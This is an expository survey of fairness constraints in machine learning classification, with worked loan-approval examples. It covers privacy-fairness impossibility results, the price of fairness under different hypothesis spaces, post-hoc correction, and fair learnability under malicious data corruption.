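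Applying the constraint only to people who would repay gives the same equation, so equal opportunity alone is enough to leave only constant classifiers. Demographic parity does not have this effect, because half of each group has a good signal. The result also depends on the bank not seeing the group. If the bank knew the group, it could flip the signal for group 0 at random with probability 2ε, so that both groups had equally noisy signals. This would satisfy equalized odds with risk 2ε.

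Here, tolerating a small gap greatly reduces the risk. The gap is 2ε|p_good − p_bad|, so trusting the signal completely gives D_odds = 2ε. With ε = 0.05, a bank that tolerates a gap of 0.10 can have a risk of 0.05, compared with 0.50 under exact fairness. A bank that tolerates a gap of only 0.05 can follow the signal half the time and toss a coin the other half, for a risk of 0.275.

### Fairness combined with privacy

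Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence what a learner returns. The learner has to randomise, and small changes to the data may change the probabilities of its outputs only slightly. In the strict version, called pure differential privacy, a learner L must satisfy

Pr( L(D) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε × Pr( L(D′) ∈ S )

for every set S of classifiers and every pair of neighbouring databases D and D′. Here ε is a privacy parameter, unrelated to the noise level above, and smaller values give more privacy. A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right side.

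*On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) reports that in some cases differential privacy rules out exactly equal error rates, even for a learner that knows the whole distribution. In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal found a mistake in the proof. The proof takes a classifier that is fair on one distribution and constructs a neighbouring distribution on which it is supposed to be unfair, with a true positive rate slightly below 1/4 for one group and slightly above 1/4 for the other. Agarwal calculates that both rates are 1, so the classifier is still fair there. Agarwal attributes the mistake to a misuse of conditional probability and sees no way to repair the proof within the same approach, but thinks the claim is correct.

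Agarwal then proves a stronger theorem by a different route. It applies to a learner that meets three conditions:

- it satisfies pure differential privacy, for any finite ε
- it must cope with every possible distribution
- every classifier it might return must be fair, at least approximately, on the distribution it was given.

Such a learner can return only constant classifiers. The theorem covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It holds whether the learner has a finite sample or the entire distribution, so more data cannot remove the restriction.

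The proof begins with a classifier h that the learner returns with positive probability on some distribution D. On a neighbouring distribution the probability may be smaller, but it cannot be 0, because the privacy inequality would then require a positive number to be at most e^ε × 0. The same holds for the neighbour's neighbours. If two distributions count as neighbours when their total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most 0.01, then a chain of 100 steps links D to any other distribution. With ε = 0.1, the probability of returning h may shrink along the chain by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, but it never reaches 0. The learner therefore has a positive probability of returning h on every distribution. Since everything it might return has to be fair, h must be fair on every distribution, which is true only of constant classifiers.

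Tolerating a small gap does not help a learner that returns deterministic classifiers, because every non-constant one has a gap of 1 on some distribution. If the tolerance is α, however, a learner may return randomised classifiers whose approval probabilities all lie within α of each other. Such a classifier is a mixture that puts weight 1 − α on a constant, so its accuracy exceeds τ by at most α times the difference between the Bayes classifier's accuracy and τ.

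Tolerating a small probability of failure does help. The learner in the proof might return an unfair classifier only once in many thousands of runs, but even that violates the requirement that fairness hold with certainty. Cummings and colleagues show that a private PAC learner exists that is approximately fair with high probability, and give an efficient algorithm with the same kind of guarantees. Loosening the privacy condition is another option. Agarwal cites two algorithms by Jagielski and colleagues that combine (ε, δ)-differential privacy with equalized odds. Agarwal leaves open whether the theorem would still hold if the learner only had to handle well-behaved distributions.

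### Equal rates on a finite sample

Training can also produce a constant classifier even when a better fair classifier exists for the population. This sometimes happens when a finished classifier is corrected to make it fair, or when the learner must achieve exactly equal rates in its training sample.

Woodworth and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a very small sample. Suppose it contains two people with label 1 in group 0 and three in group 1. A deterministic classifier can have a true positive rate of 0, 1/2 or 1 in group 0, and of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in group 1, so the groups' rates can match only at 0 or 1. If the same is true of the false positive rates among people with label 0, equalized odds allows only the two constant classifiers, the perfect predictor and the classifier that is wrong about every example. Equal opportunity is more lenient because it places no condition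 on people with label 0. It would allow a classifier that approves everyone who would repay and a few who would default.

Larger samples can have the same problem. The rates that both groups can attain are the multiples of 1/g, where g is the greatest common divisor of the two counts. Treated as a sample, the loan table has 100 people in group 0 who would repay and 600 in group 1, so g = 100 and the groups' rates can match at any whole percentage. If group 0 had one more person who would repay, the counts would be 101 and 600, which have no common factor above 1. The rates could then match only if the classifier approved all of the people who would repay or none of them.

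Nothing about lending has changed, and a tiny tolerance solves the problem, because every possible rate in group 0 is within 1/1200 of a possible rate in group 1. Even in the sample with groups of two and three people, the smallest gap between the groups' intermediate rates is only 1/6.

Woodworth and colleagues have a second reason for using a tolerance. Rates that match exactly across groups in the sample will almost certainly differ in the population, so requiring an exact match rules out useful classifiers without achieving exact fairness.

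### Fair classifiers that take too long to find

Limits on computing time can also prevent a learner from finding a good classifier. This happens in the task that Rothblum and Yona construct for perfect metric-fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances of approval.

In a simplified version, each person is a string of n plus and minus signs, and one of the signs is the label. Without a fairness requirement, there is nothing to learn because the classifier can just read off that sign. The learner also receives one of two kinds of metric. The harmless kind puts every two people at distance 1, so it allows any classifier. The restrictive kind gives each person a hidden counterpart with the opposite label, at distance 0. A perfectly fair classifier must then give both members of a pair the same approval probability p. It errs with probability 1 − p on the person whose label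 is plus and with probability p on the other, so its average error on the pair is 1/2. Every person belongs to such a pair, so the overall error is also 1/2.

It is hard to tell which kind of metric one has. The construction uses a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one. No polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, can distinguish the longer string from a truly random one. The description of the metric includes a string of 2n bits. If the generator produced that string from a shorter one, the shorter string encodes which signs to flip to get from a person to their counterpart. If the 2n-bit string is truly random, there is almost certainly no such shorter string, and therefore no counterparts.

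A polynomial-time learner must therefore behave nearly the same in both cases. If it often returns an accurate classifier when the metric is harmless, it will do so about as often when the metric is restrictive, where an accurate classifier is unfair. To guarantee fairness, it has to return a classifier with error close to 1/2 every time. Allowing improper learners makes no difference, because the limit of 1/2 applies to every perfectly fair classifier under the restrictive metric. The result relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. A learner with exponential time could check every pair of people for each candidate classifier.

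The relaxed condition avoids the problem because it tolerates violations in a small share of randomly drawn pairs. Two people drawn at random are counterparts with probability about 2^(−n), or about one in a billion for n = 30, so the accurate classifier passes even under the restrictive metric. But the relaxation disregards a violation that affects everyone, because the classifier gives each person the opposite prediction from their counterpart, whom the metric treats as identical to them. Rothblum and Yona concede that their metrics are arguably contrived, and they leave open whether perfect fairness is computationally feasible for more natural ones.

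## How a restricted hypothesis space changes the cost of fairness

Fairness can seem to add a lot of risk because of the population, but also because of the rules the bank is willing to consider. The added risk is usually measured by subtracting the lowest risk in H from the lowest risk among the fair classifiers in H. This difference is often called the price of fairness. Changing H can reduce it from a large value to zero, even if the population and the fairness criterion stay the same.

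### Three hypothesis spaces for one population

Woodworth and colleagues describe a population with a single yes-or-no feature X. Half the applicants would repay. The group A agrees with the label Y with probability 1 − ε, and X agrees with it with probability 1 − 2ε. A and X are independent given Y, so once we know whether someone would repay, their group tells us nothing more about their feature. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 applicants, the population looks like this:

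| Group A | Feature X | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 360 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 40 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 90 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 360 |

Suppose the bank uses only A. Apart from the two constants, its deterministic rules are "approve group 1" and "approve group 0". Approving group 1 has a risk of 0.1, but its true positive rate is 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 0, so D_odds = 1. Approving group 0 is just as unfair and far less accurate. Only the constants satisfy equalized odds, and each has a risk of 0.5.

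Now suppose the bank uses only X. The most accurate rule is then to approve everyone with X = 1, which has a risk of 0.2. The true positive rate is 0.8 in both groups (360/450 in group 1 and 40/50 in group 0) and the false positive rate is 0.2 in both, so this rule is already fair.

If the bank uses both A and X, its most accurate rule is still to approve group 1, because most people in both of that group's rows would repay and most people in group 0's rows would default. To find the fair rules, let p_1 and p_0 be the approval probabilities in one group for people with X = 1 and X = 0. That group's rates are

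TPR = 0.8 p_1 + 0.2 p_0 and FPR = 0.2 p_1 + 0.8 p_0.

These two equations have only one solution for p_1 and p_0, so if the groups have the same rates, they must have the same approval probabilities. Every fair rule therefore ignores the group, and the best one approves everyone with X = 1.

| Rules in H may use | Lowest risk | Lowest fair risk | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| only A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
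| only X | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A and X | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The contrast grows as the noise shrinks. With ε = 0.01, the prices are 0.49, 0 and 0.01.

A low cost of fairness, meaning a small difference between the lowest fair risk and the lowest risk, isn't necessarily good. A bank that stops using A reduces this difference from 0.1 to 0, but only because its best unconstrained rule gets worse, while its best fair rule stays the same. A bank that starts with A and adds X makes a real improvement by reducing its lowest fair risk from 0.5 to 0.2. Adding classifiers to H can never raise the lowest risk or the lowest fair risk, but it can increase or decrease the difference between them.

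### Correcting a classifier after training

Hardt and colleagues proposed a way to make a trained classifier fair without retraining it. The bank chooses an approval probability for each of the four combinations of the classifier's prediction and the applicant's group, to minimise error under equalized odds. The method doesn't need the applicant's features, so it works even on a classifier bought from a vendor.

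Woodworth and colleagues use their population to show how much accuracy the correction can lose. A bank that considers every possible rule will train the most accurate one, "approve group 1". The prediction then repeats the group, so the correction can set only one approval probability per group. Equalized odds requires the two probabilities to be equal, so the result is a constant with a risk of 0.5. Yet the bank could have chosen "approve if X = 1", which is exactly fair and has a risk of 0.2. In effect, the correction was limited to rules that use only A, even though the bank had trained on both inputs.

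The trained classifier discards information the correction needs. Suppose the bank instead trains a score by minimising squared loss, the average squared difference between score and label. With no restriction on H, the best score is the repayment rate of each row, about 0.97, 0.69, 0.31 and 0.03. The score and the group together determine X, so the correction can return the fair rule. Hardt and colleagues proved that correcting this ideal score always gives a fair classifier at least as accurate as any other fair classifier.

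That guarantee can fail when H is restricted, as it usually has to be when a learner has limited data. In the second example from Woodworth and colleagues, H contains the linear scores

w_1 X + w_2 A + b, with |w_1| + |w_2| ≤ 1/2 − 2ε.

For ε = 0.1 the limit on the weights is 0.3. Without it, the best linear score would have a weight of about 0.28 on X and 0.67 on A. With it, the whole allowance goes to A, the slightly better predictor, and the best score is 0.3A + 0.35. This score again reveals only the group, so the correction has to return a constant. The score 0.3X + 0.35 obeys the same limit, is exactly fair and has a squared loss of 0.1825. (The paper's formula has a plus sign where it needs a minus, and gives 0.2425.)

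A sparsity limit, which allows a score to use only one feature, has the same effect. The table gives the losses for ε = 0.1. Hinge loss is a common substitute for the error count and is easier to minimise.

| Hypothesis space | Loss | Trained predictor | A fair predictor in H | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | Share of errors | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| All rules | Hinge | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
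| Linear, weights limited to 0.3 | Squared | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Linear, one feature | Squared | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

A small change in the limit can affect the outcome. In this population, the best linear score starts to use X once the limit exceeds about 0.385. Any positive weight on X gives different scores to people in the same group whose features differ. The correction can then recover X, and the corrected classifier's risk drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

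Correction works much better on a classifier that is already nearly fair. Woodworth and colleagues prove that correction raises the risk by at most the classifier's D_odds. For "approve group 1", D_odds is 1, so this bound is useless. They therefore recommend training under an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data and correcting the resulting classifier on the other half.

The correction is still worthwhile because a fairness constraint on the training sample is less reliable when H is large. The proof uses a space with one exactly fair rule, which has the same small probability of being wrong about each person. The other rules are wrong only about people in one group who would repay. With enough of these rules, one will probably make no mistakes on the sample, so it will look both perfect and fair. If the sample has 1,000 people and the rarest combination of group and label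 makes up a tenth of the population, then with probability at least 1/2 the chosen rule can have a D_odds of about 0.04 when H has a thousand rules and 0.09 when it has a million. The correction step chooses only four probabilities, so its reliability doesn't depend on the size of H.

### Spaces whose only fair members are constants

Woodworth and colleagues remark that for many distributions and hypothesis spaces, the only fair deterministic classifiers are constant. The space that uses only A is one example. Under demographic parity, the space that uses only X is another, because 74% of group 1 and 26% of group 0 have X = 1. The price of fairness in that space is 0 under equalized odds but 0.3 under demographic parity.

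Larger spaces can have the same problem. Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and approves those who score at least θ. Among people who would default, scores are uniform in both groups. Among people who would repay, a share θ² of group 0 and θ³ of group 1 score below θ, so the score is slightly more informative about group 1. The false positive rate is 1 − θ in both groups, but the true positive rates are 1 − θ² and 1 − θ³. These match only when θ is 0 or 1, where the bank approves everybody or nobody. Separate thresholds for each group don't help, because equal false positive rates require equal thresholds.

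H contains infinitely many classifiers here, but equalized odds imposes two equations and the bank can adjust only one or two numbers. If the groups are equally large and half of each would repay, the best single threshold is about 0.55, with a risk of 0.34. Satisfying equalized odds exactly raises the risk to 0.5, an increase of 0.16. The best threshold has a D_odds of only 0.14, so a bank that tolerates a gap of 0.15 can use it with no increase in risk.

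Equalized odds is even more demanding for a score than for a single decision, since the groups' rates must match at every threshold. According to Woodworth and colleagues, a non-constant linear score can meet this requirement only if the distribution is rather special. They propose a weaker criterion, equalized correlations, which requires a score R to satisfy

Cov(R, A) × Var(Y) = Cov(R, Y) × Cov(Y, A).

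For linear scores, equalized correlations is a single linear equation in the weights, so a space with two or more independent features always contains a non-constant solution. In the population of 1,000 applicants, the equation reduces to w_2 = 0, so the solutions are exactly the scores that ignore the group. Equalized correlations and equalized odds also agree for linear scores when the features, group and label are jointly Gaussian. In other populations, a score can satisfy equalized correlations but violate equalized odds.

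### Constants as a guarantee that a fair classifier exists

Researchers also use constant classifiers to guarantee that H contains a fair classifier, which a learner needs if it must return one from H. This guarantee requires no knowledge of the population.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) relies on this guarantee to impose many constraints at once. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, a classifier that approves only black men and white women approves half of each race and half of each gender, but no black women. To prevent this, the paper limits how far any subgroup's false positive rate may differ from the overall rate, and allows for exponentially many subgroups. It isn't obvious that any classifier can meet so many constraints, so the paper assumes that H contains a constant classifier, which meets all of them on any distribution.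 *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) has a similar existence theorem for a different fairness criterion, and notes that almost all practical models, including logistic regression and neural networks, allow constant functions.

The price of fairness may not exist if the hypothesis space H contains no constant classifiers. If the bank can only choose between "approve group 1" and "approve group 0", it has no fair option and therefore no lowest fair risk. With the constants added, the price of fairness is 0.4. H can also exclude the constants by accident. For example, if a bank considers only income thresholds between 20,000 and 50,000, and some applicants earn less than 20,000 and others more than 50,000, then H contains no constant.

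If H contains both constant classifiers, they also limit the accuracy lost by requiring fairness. The lowest fair risk is at most 1 − τ, where τ is trivial accuracy, so the accuracy lost is at most the accuracy of the best classifier in H minus τ. The A-only space reaches this limit, with a best accuracy of 0.9, a trivial accuracy of 0.5 and a loss of 0.4. If H contains only one constant, the guarantee is weaker, because that constant may be the less accurate of the two.

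*Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) points out that constants no longer guarantee a solution in ranking. The paper studies systems such as job platforms, which order offers for each user. A user's utility is the attention that the ranking gives to offers that interest the user, divided by the most that any ranking could give those offers. Utility parity requires the average utility to be the same in both groups. The closest thing to a constant classifier is a platform that shows everyone the same list, but that list can serve one group better than the other because people want different jobs.

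Suppose a list contains two job offers, one managerial and one administrative, and the top position gets two thirds of the attention. Someone who wants only one of the offers has a utility of 1 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second. If 80% of men and 40% of women want the managerial job and the rest want the administrative one, putting the managerial job first gives men an average utility of 0.9 and women 0.7. The opposite order gives men 0.6 and women 0.8. Neither order satisfies parity, but choosing between them with a coin toss gives both groups an average of 0.75.

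The coin toss works because the two lists favour different groups. Taturyan and colleagues prove that if every available ranking policy favours the same group, no mixture of them can reach parity. Sometimes no policy of any kind can reach it. For example, if every woman wants both jobs and every man wants only one, women have a utility of 1 with either order. Parity then requires the platform to put the right job first for every man, which it can't do unless it knows which job each man wants.

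Their experiments on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings, show the problem in practice. They combined 19 ranking policies and required nearly equal utility for women and men in each of six genres, at a chosen target level. When the target was the level of their unconstrained ranker, a solution existed for six of ten random splits of the data. Lowering the target to 95% of that level gave a solution for nine splits, and lowering it to 90% gave one for all ten.

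### When no classifier in the space works well for a subgroup

A restricted space can also force fair classifiers to have a high average loss, because all of its classifiers do badly on some part of the population. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves a general bound for this case. Let a(h) be the average loss of a classifier, where the loss is any non-negative measure, such as 1 for each wrong prediction. Let p be the share of people in some subgroup, a_b(h) the average loss within the subgroup, and r the average loss outside the subgroup divided by a_b(h). Equal treatment means r = 1.

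The theorem requires the lowest subgroup cost that any classifier in H can achieve, written a_b*, to be above zero. Every h in H then satisfies

- a(h) ≥ r a_b* if r ≤ 1
- a(h) ≥ r (1 − p) a_b* if r > 1.

The proof uses the identity a(h) = a_b(h) × (p + (1 − p) r). The first factor is at least a_b*, and the second is at least r in one case and at least r(1 − p) in the other. Keeping the second factor exact gives the sharper bound a(h) ≥ a_b* × (p + (1 − p) r).

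For example, suppose 20% of applicants are self-employed and every classifier in H is wrong about at least 30% of them, although some classifier in H is right about everyone else. Without a fairness requirement, the overall risk can be as low as 0.06. If error rates must be equal, the risk is at least 0.30, and the bank can equalize them only by making more mistakes about employees. More training data can't change this, but a feature that helps predict which self-employed people repay might.

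Similarly, if the absolute gap between the two error rates is at most Δ, the overall risk is at least a_b* − (1 − p)Δ. With Δ = 0.05, the lower bound is 0.26 in this example.

Constant classifiers limit what the theorem covers. Than expresses demographic parity by counting each approval as a cost of 1. If H contains always-0, which approves no one, the lowest cost in every subgroup is 0, so the theorem's condition fails and it gives no bound. The same happens when the cost counts false negatives and H contains always-1. The theorem is more useful when the cost is the error rate, because a constant then has zero cost only in a subgroup whose members all have the label it predicts.

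A rule can also have equal error rates without satisfying equalized odds. In the population of 1,000 applicants, "approve group 1" misclassifies 10% of each group, so r = 1 and the rule counts as perfectly fair by error rate, even though its D_odds is 1.

The paper's other two theorems concern the population and the learner. The first gives the same bound when even the best possible rule, inside or outside H, has a positive cost in the subgroup. The second states that, even when a perfect rule exists, for every learner there is a distribution on which the expected value of a slightly modified r is at least 1/4. Equal treatment corresponds to r = 1, so this bound alone does not show that the groups fare differently.

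Than prefers ratios to absolute gaps because a gap ignores how large the rates are. Error rates of 0.51 and 0.50 differ by 0.01, as do rates of 0.02 and 0.01, but only in the second pair is one group's error rate twice the other's. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also uses a ratio in its four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's.

When both rates are close to zero, a trivial difference can produce a huge ratio, so Than's theorem about learners sets a minimum for the denominator. The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. If a bank approves 99% of one group and 98% of another, the absolute gap is 0.01 for both approvals and refusals, but the ratio is almost 1 for approvals and 2 for refusals.

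### What a reported cost has to specify

A price of fairness means little unless readers know which classifiers were available. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026), the optimal trade-off is the Pareto front of a stated set of classifiers, so a different set may have a different optimal trade-off.

On real data, the accuracy lost to a fairness correction also varies with the model. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) compares three kinds of model that were trained on the same 18,692 law school records to predict who would pass the bar exam, then corrected for demographic parity. The correction removed 96 to 97% of the gap in predicted pass rates between racial groups in all three. It reduced accuracy by 0.159 for gradient boosting and 0.148 for logistic regression, but by only 0.010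 for a random forest.

Not all of that loss is due to fairness. The corrected models used thresholds that maximise balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people who pass and people who fail, while the original models used a standard threshold. Narla acknowledges that the study did not include an unconstrained model tuned for balanced accuracy, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

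A useful report should therefore give both risks and their difference, all measured with the same objective. It should list the inputs the rules could use, including whether they could use the group, and any limits on the rules' weights or complexity. It should also state whether H contained constants and whether the fair classifier came from training or from a later correction. In the population of 1,000 applicants, a bank that reports only that fairness raises risk by 0.4 may conclude that the increase is too large to accept. If it also reports that its rules used only A and that its best fair rule was a constant, the obvious next step is to look for a feature like X.

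## Learnability of one hypothesis space and of a class of spaces

The accuracy lost by requiring fairness depends on which classifiers the hypothesis space H contains, and so does any claim that fairness is hard to learn. Konstantinov and Lampert study how fair a classifier can be if someone has tampered with the training data. They answer this question for a class of hypothesis spaces, such as all finite ones, because a constant classifier makes the answer trivial for many single spaces.

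In this setting, a malicious adversary of power α < 1/2 controls each training record independently with probability α and may replace the records it controls with anything. The adversary knows the population, the learner and the clean records. The learner receives only the corrupted sample and must return a classifier from H. The excess risk and excess deviation are how much that classifier's risk and deviation in the true population exceed those of the best classifier in H. More data cannot remove the problem, because the corrupted share stays the same.

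### From constants to classes of spaces

The argument has four steps:

1. Learnability can be a property of one hypothesis space or of a class of spaces.
2. If H contains a constant classifier, a learner that always returns it is perfectly fair, whatever the population and whatever the adversary does.
3. No positive lower bound on unfairness can therefore hold for every H.
4. A proof that fairness is hard must exhibit a particular H, and what it refutes is a guarantee for every space in a class.

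The second step only requires the hypothesis space to contain the constant classifier. For example, the rules "approve if income exceeds θ" include it when θ can be lower than every applicant's income, since such a rule approves everyone.

The move to classes of hypothesis spaces in the fourth step is partly a choice. The earlier steps rule out a lower bound on unfairness that covers every H, but one could still try to sort single spaces into hard and easy ones. Konstantinov and Lampert do not attempt this, and write only that they "opt" to study classes.

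### The classic lower bound on error

The third step relies on a contrast with error. Konstantinov and Lampert write that a lower bound on excess risk holds for any hypothesis space and credit it to Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, but the theorem in that paper holds only for spaces that meet a condition.

Kearns and Li prove that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the corrupted share reaches ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 10%, the limit is about 9% of the records. The result holds for any amount of data and any hypothesis space the learner chooses its answer from, but the space that contains the true labelling rule must be "distinct". A space is distinct if it contains two classifiers that both approve some input, both refuse another, and each approve an input that the other refuses.

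A space that contains only always-1 and always-0 is not distinct. The income rules are not distinct either, because every applicant who passes a high threshold also passes a lower one. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* similarly qualifies the limit, stating it for "any nontrivial target class".

Kearns and Li assume that some classifier in the space labels every clean record correctly. Konstantinov and Lampert allow uncertain labels, and their bound then holds whenever H contains at least two different classifiers. Two such classifiers disagree about some applicant x. Suppose there are two populations in which everyone has the same features as x, and a share 1/2 + g would repay in the first but only 1/2 − g in the second. The better decision is to approve x in the first population and refuse x in the second, and the opposite decision raises the error rate by 2g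 in either case.

The adversary turns the records it controls into defaulters in the first population and into people who repay in the second. The corrupted data then show repayment rates of

(1 − α)(1/2 + g) and (1 − α)(1/2 − g) + α.

If 2g = α/(1 − α), both rates are exactly 1/2, so the data have the same distribution in both populations. Any learner therefore makes the wrong choice with probability at least 1/2 in one of them, and its excess risk when it does is α/(1 − α), or about 0.053 when 5% of the records are corrupted.

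Apart from sampling error, empirical risk minimisation has an excess risk of at most α/(1 − α). It picks a classifier that makes no more mistakes on the corrupted data than the best one, and each corrupted record can favour the worse classifier by at most one mistake. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee with the same limit for every learnable space, and extends it to problems where only certain distributions can occur. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that randomised classifiers can halve this limit for every space of finite VC dimension when a classifier in H labels the clean data correctly.

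The premise therefore needs only a small correction, because the bound on error holds for every H with at least two classifiers. We can't draw any conclusion about unfairness from the same construction, because everyone in it has the same features, so every classifier acts as a constant and has deviation 0.

### The quantifiers side by side

These results differ in the order of "every" and "some". Each column of the table reads from top to bottom, and each choice may depend on the ones above it.

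| | Lower bound on error | Hardness of fairness | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis space | every H with two or more classifiers | some H in the class | every H in the class |
| Learner | every learner | every learner | some learner |
| Population and adversary | some pair | some pair | every pair |
| Probability | at least 1/2 | at least 1/2 | at least 1 − δ, for any chosen δ |
| Conclusion | excess risk is at least a certain amount | excess risk and excess deviation are both at least certain amounts | the excess is at most a certain amount, given enough data |

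In the hardness column, H is fixed before the learner is chosen, so even a learner with complete knowledge of H and designed only for that space fails. The claim would be weaker if the learner were fixed first, because each learner would fail on some space, but a different learner might do well there.

The hardness claim holds only if the population is chosen after the learner. If the population were chosen first, a learner could return the best classifier for it without looking at any data. In Konstantinov and Lampert's proof, H consists of two classifiers, and the adversary can make two populations indistinguishable. One classifier is both more accurate and fairer in the first population, and the other is in the second, so every learner is likely to choose the worse classifier in at least one population.

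Swapping "every" and "some" in the first three rows of the guarantee negates it and gives the hardness column. The two results therefore limit each other. If the adversary can force an excess of 0.1 on some space in the class, no guarantee for the whole class can bound the excess by 0.05 with high probability. Konstantinov and Lampert prove both kinds of result, and their upper and lower bounds on the excess agree up to constant factors.

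The hard space is finite, while the guarantees on the weighted objective hold for every space of finite VC dimension. Every finite space has finite VC dimension, so both results apply to the class of finite spaces and to the larger class of spaces with finite VC dimension.

### Why ordinary PAC learning does not need classes

In ordinary PAC learning with clean data, a hypothesis space is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, so we can decide learnability for each space separately. The statement that all finite hypothesis spaces are learnable only summarizes these individual results.

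The VC dimension can play this role partly because it never falls when H grows. A space too rich to learn stays too rich if we add classifiers. The lower bound on error under corruption also never falls when H grows, since two classifiers that disagree still disagree after others are added.

Unfairness is different. If the adversary can force excess unfairness on every learner in some space, adding always-1 to that space lets the learner return always-1 and have deviation 0. A space that contains a hard space is therefore not necessarily hard itself. For example, a big neural network can represent both classifiers from Konstantinov and Lampert's proof, but it can usually represent a constant classifier as well.

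Hopkins and colleagues suggest that if learners can have a desirable property on finite spaces, a version of it usually extends to every learnable space. They stress that this is a guiding principle, not a theorem. It works for tolerance of corrupted data when only error matters. When unfairness also matters, there are spaces of only two classifiers on which every learner fails, so there is no general result for finite spaces to extend.

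### Excluding constants

One could avoid the problems constant classifiers cause by studying only hypothesis spaces without them, but H may then contain no fair classifier for the population at hand. Excluding constants also does not restore a lower bound on unfairness for every remaining space.

Suppose H contains 1,000 rules, each of which rejects everyone in a different postcode and approves everyone else. None of these rules is constant. The demographic parity deviation of a rule is the difference between the share of group 0 and the share of group 1 who live in the postcode it rejects. Within each group, these shares add up to at most 1, so the 1,000 deviations add up to at most 2.

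A learner can now pick a rule at random without looking at its data. The rule's average deviation is at most 2/1,000 = 0.002, so the deviation exceeds 0.04 with probability at most 5%. This holds for every population and every adversary. The same calculation works for equal opportunity, using only the people who would repay. Adding more postcodes brings this upper bound as close to 0 as we like, so no positive lower bound can hold for all finite hypothesis spaces without constant classifiers.

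Each of these 1,000 rules is very unfair in some population, but at most a few are very unfair in any one population, so a rule chosen at random is rarely very unfair.

One could exclude near-constants too, but that requires choosing a cutoff, and a rule's approval rate depends on the population. Removing constants from H also restricts only proper learners, since an improper learner may return a classifier outside H, such as always-1. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) accordingly describes the hardness result as one about proper learners.

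### Scoring error and unfairness together

Another response is to judge a learner on accuracy as well as fairness. In their work on metric-fairness, Rothblum and Yona call a learner successful if its classifier is sufficiently fair and, with high probability, nearly as accurate as the best sufficiently fair classifier in H. Returning a constant then counts as success only if no sufficiently fair classifier in H is much more accurate.

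Under a definition like this, one can ask whether a particular H is learnable. Using Rothblum and Yona's definition, Hopkins and colleagues prove that if a learner succeeds on a given space whenever the space contains a fair classifier that makes no mistakes, then some learner also succeeds on that space with arbitrary labels. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) also defines fair learnability for a single H. Its definition requires one learner to work for any number of groups, any distribution within each group and any weights on the groups. With only one group, this reduces to ordinary PAC learning.

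Konstantinov and Lampert also accept the point, since their weighted objective combines risk and deviation. On the loan table with λ = 0.1, the objective is 0.30 for always-1 and 0.24 for the bank's ordinary classifier. If H contains both, a learner that always returns always-1 exceeds the lowest achievable value by at least 0.06.

Joint scoring still doesn't produce one lower bound that holds for every H. In the hardness result for the weighted objective, the unavoidable excess grows in proportion to λ. But the score of always-1 is its risk, which is at most 1 for any λ, so for large λ the bound fails on any space that contains always-1.

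For small λ, adding constants may not help the learner. Consider a hypothesis space containing the two classifiers from Konstantinov and Lampert's proof and both constants. Group 0 is a fifth of the population, and the adversary controls about 3.8% of the records. In either of the two populations, the scores are as follows.

| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the two classifiers | 0.09 | 0.88 |
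| The worse of the two | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| Always-1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always-0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With λ = 0.1, the learner cannot determine which classifier is better, and always-1 scores worse than a wrong guess, so the space is hard to learn even though it contains constants. With λ = 1, always-1 has the lowest score in both populations, so the learner can return it with zero excess. Joint scoring therefore makes learnability meaningful for a single space, but whether a space is learnable can depend on λ.

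### What one contrived space can prove

Blum and colleagues call the hypothesis space and distribution behind the hardness result synthetic. Two classifiers that differ on two inputs do not look much like a credit model, so it is fair to ask why they matter.

A single finite hypothesis space on which every learner fails, however odd it looks, is enough to show that no learner can succeed at fairness on corrupted data for all finite spaces. With clean data, by contrast, ERM is a successful learner for all finite spaces.

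The example also applies to spaces with more than two members. Both populations in the proof contain only four kinds of applicant, so it does not matter how the classifiers behave on any other input. H may even be infinite, provided that its members produce only the same two patterns of approval on those four inputs. Including always-1 would violate this condition by adding a third pattern.

The hard example does not show that hard spaces are common. Blum and colleagues obtain much better results by letting the learner mix the classifiers in H with coin tosses, which smooths the space. They suggest that many natural hypothesis spaces are already smooth in this way. If so, the hard example may be unusual among the spaces people use, but the paper does not test this conjecture on particular spaces.

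### The space a bank actually uses

The hardness result is a worst case over all finite hypothesis spaces, so a bank that works with one space H cannot conclude from it that its own rules are hard to learn fairly. The hard space may be one that the bank would never consider.

The guarantee, by contrast, holds for every H in the class, including the bank's. If the bank's rules have a finite VC dimension, the bank can use it without knowing whether its space is hard or easy. But the guarantee may be very loose, because it allows for some excess unfairness even when H contains always-1, which would remove all of that unfairness but reduce accuracy.

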